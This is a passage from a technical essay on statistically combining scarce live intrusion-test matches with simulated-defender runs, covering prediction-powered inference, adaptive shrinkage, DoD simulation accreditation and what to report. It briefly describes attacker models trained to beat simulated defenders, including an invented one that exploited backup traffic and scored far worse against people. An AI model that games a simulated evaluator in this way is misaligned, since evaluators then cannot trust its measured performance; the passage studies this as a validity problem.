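estimate = w × PPI estimate + (1 − w) × simulated average, with w = ω/(ω + v).

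Here v is the variance of that attacker's PPI estimate, and ω is the same for all attackers. The method sets ω to minimise an estimate of the average squared error across them. If simulated averages have usually been close to the corrected ones, ω is small and the live matches get less weight. The method therefore pools information across attackers about how large the gaps between the two averages tend to be, but not about their direction.

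If earlier gaps all point the same way, the evaluator can shrink toward the reused estimate instead of the raw simulated average. Suppose the new attacker wins 2 of its 5 fresh matches. The live average of 0.40 has a variance of about 0.048, and the old gap has a variance of about 0.015. If gaps typically differ between attackers by τ, the weight on the fresh matches is

(τ² + 0.015) / (τ² + 0.015 + 0.048).

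| Typical difference between attackers' gaps, τ | Weight on the 5 fresh matches | Estimated live rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

The evaluator has to learn τ from more than a few earlier attackers. With 12 matched pairs per attacker, chance alone would scatter the measured gaps by about 0.12, enough to hide a real τ of 0.10. Li and Ignatiadis prove that their method does at least as well as tuned PPI or the simulated averages when the number of related problems becomes large, assuming the variances and correlations are known. Their artificial test had 200 problems with 20 labelled cases each.

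In that test, adaptive shrinkage lowered the average squared error by 91% with a good predictor and by 21% with a flawed one, compared with using the labelled cases alone. Skipping the PPI correction and shrinking the labelled averages directly toward the flawed predictions raised the error by 21%. The correction within each problem is therefore essential, but an evaluator with two or three live matches per attacker can hardly apply it.

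The guarantee also covers only the average error over all the problems. On Amazon reviews, the method lowered the average squared error by 65% with one predictor and 86% with a better one. But 29% and 19% of the individual estimates, respectively, were no closer to the truth than the labelled averages. An evaluator usually cares most about the newest attacker, and sharing may make that attacker's estimate worse.

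Sharing assumes that the attackers are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance sets one apart. A model trained on the simulated defender breaks that assumption. Suppose earlier gaps were all close to −0.05, so the reused estimate for the new attacker is 0.80, but its true live rate is 0.42. With τ set at 0.05 and the average earlier gap known precisely, five new matches get a weight of only 5%, and the estimate is about 0.78. The error is larger because the earlier attackers were so consistent. An evaluator who has a specific reason to expect a different gap should exclude that attacker from the sharing and use only that attacker's matches.

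### Validating a simulation before its results count

Military test agencies have long had to decide when simulated results can replace live ones. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) requires a test agency to compare a simulation with live data and then accredit it for its intended use. For programmes overseen by the department's director of operational testing, accreditation must come before the runs that count in the official evaluation, unless the director grants a waiver. The agency sets the acceptance criteria at the start of the process, including how much uncertainty it will tolerate. It must also review a previously validated simulation before applying it to a new use. The department's *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) gives further guidance.

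Several of the manual's rules apply well to intrusion tests. Testers must not validate a simulation with the data they used to build or fit it. They must plan how many live trials they need, for example with a power analysis, and run live and simulated trials under matching conditions. Where no live data exist, they may be unable to accredit the simulation. The manual also requires separate estimates of random and systematic uncertainty.

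In an intrusion test, the attacker is part of the simulated defender's intended use, so a defender validated against one model needs a fresh review before it is used with another. This review matters most when testers reuse an earlier gap or use a power prior, because PPI with new, randomly drawn live matches stays unbiased without accreditation. The manual lets testers extrapolate from physical laws or other well-established knowledge, as they might for a missile's flight, but there is no equivalent law for how analysts respond to an unfamiliar attacker.

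### What to report

A reader should be able to see how much of the result comes from live matches. The next table gives the main items for both attackers in the running example, assuming the evaluator chose PPI with a fixed weight of 0.5 for the old attacker.

| Item | Old attacker | New attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Live-only estimate | 0.42 (0.19 to 0.68) | None |
| Combined estimate | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.73) | 0.68 or 0.74, using the old gap |
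| Live matches | 12, each with a different team and scenario | 0 |
| Simulated runs | 3,000 in 60 scenarios | 3,000 in the same 60 |
| Correlation between live and simulated results | 0.59 (0.03 to 0.87) | Not measured |
| Weight, and when the evaluator fixed it | 0.5, before the first live match | Old gap applied in full, after the old matches |
| Gap that would overturn the claim | No claim made | −0.35, for a live rate above 50% |

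The evaluator should also name the versions of the attacker and the simulated defender, describe the human teams, and report the simulated average separately. An evaluator who uses a power prior should report the discount and the number of live matches it represents instead of the weight.

The last row of the table answers a practical question: how wrong would the simulation have to be for the conclusion to fail? For a claim that the live rate exceeds some limit,

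overturning gap = limit − simulated rate = 0.50 − 0.85 = −0.35.

The claim fails if the new attacker's success rate is at least 35 points lower against people than against simulated defenders. That gap is about twice the old one of 16.7 points, or about 2.6 times the old one in log-odds, where the threshold is −1.73. In the customer-service studies, the largest shortfalls with people were 14 points on average across all tasks and 21 points at one difficulty level, but those agents had not trained to beat the simulated customers. The invented attacker that exploited backup traffic had a shortfall of 43 points, which would overturn the claim.

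The old attacker's gap has an interval of −0.43 to 0.10, so the old matches don't rule out a gap of −0.35 even for that attacker. If the new attacker has the same gap, this interval puts its live rate between 0.42 and 0.95, or between 0.48 and 0.90 if the gap is applied in log-odds. Under a normal approximation on the probability scale, with no other prior information, the chance that the live rate exceeds 50% is then about 93%. It falls to 88% if gaps typically differ by 10 points between attackers, and to 78% if they typically differ by 20.

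The attacker would have to win at least 10 of 12 fresh live matches to establish the claim at the 5% level from those matches alone. If its true live win rate is 0.68, it has only about a 21% chance of doing so. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 45 matches.
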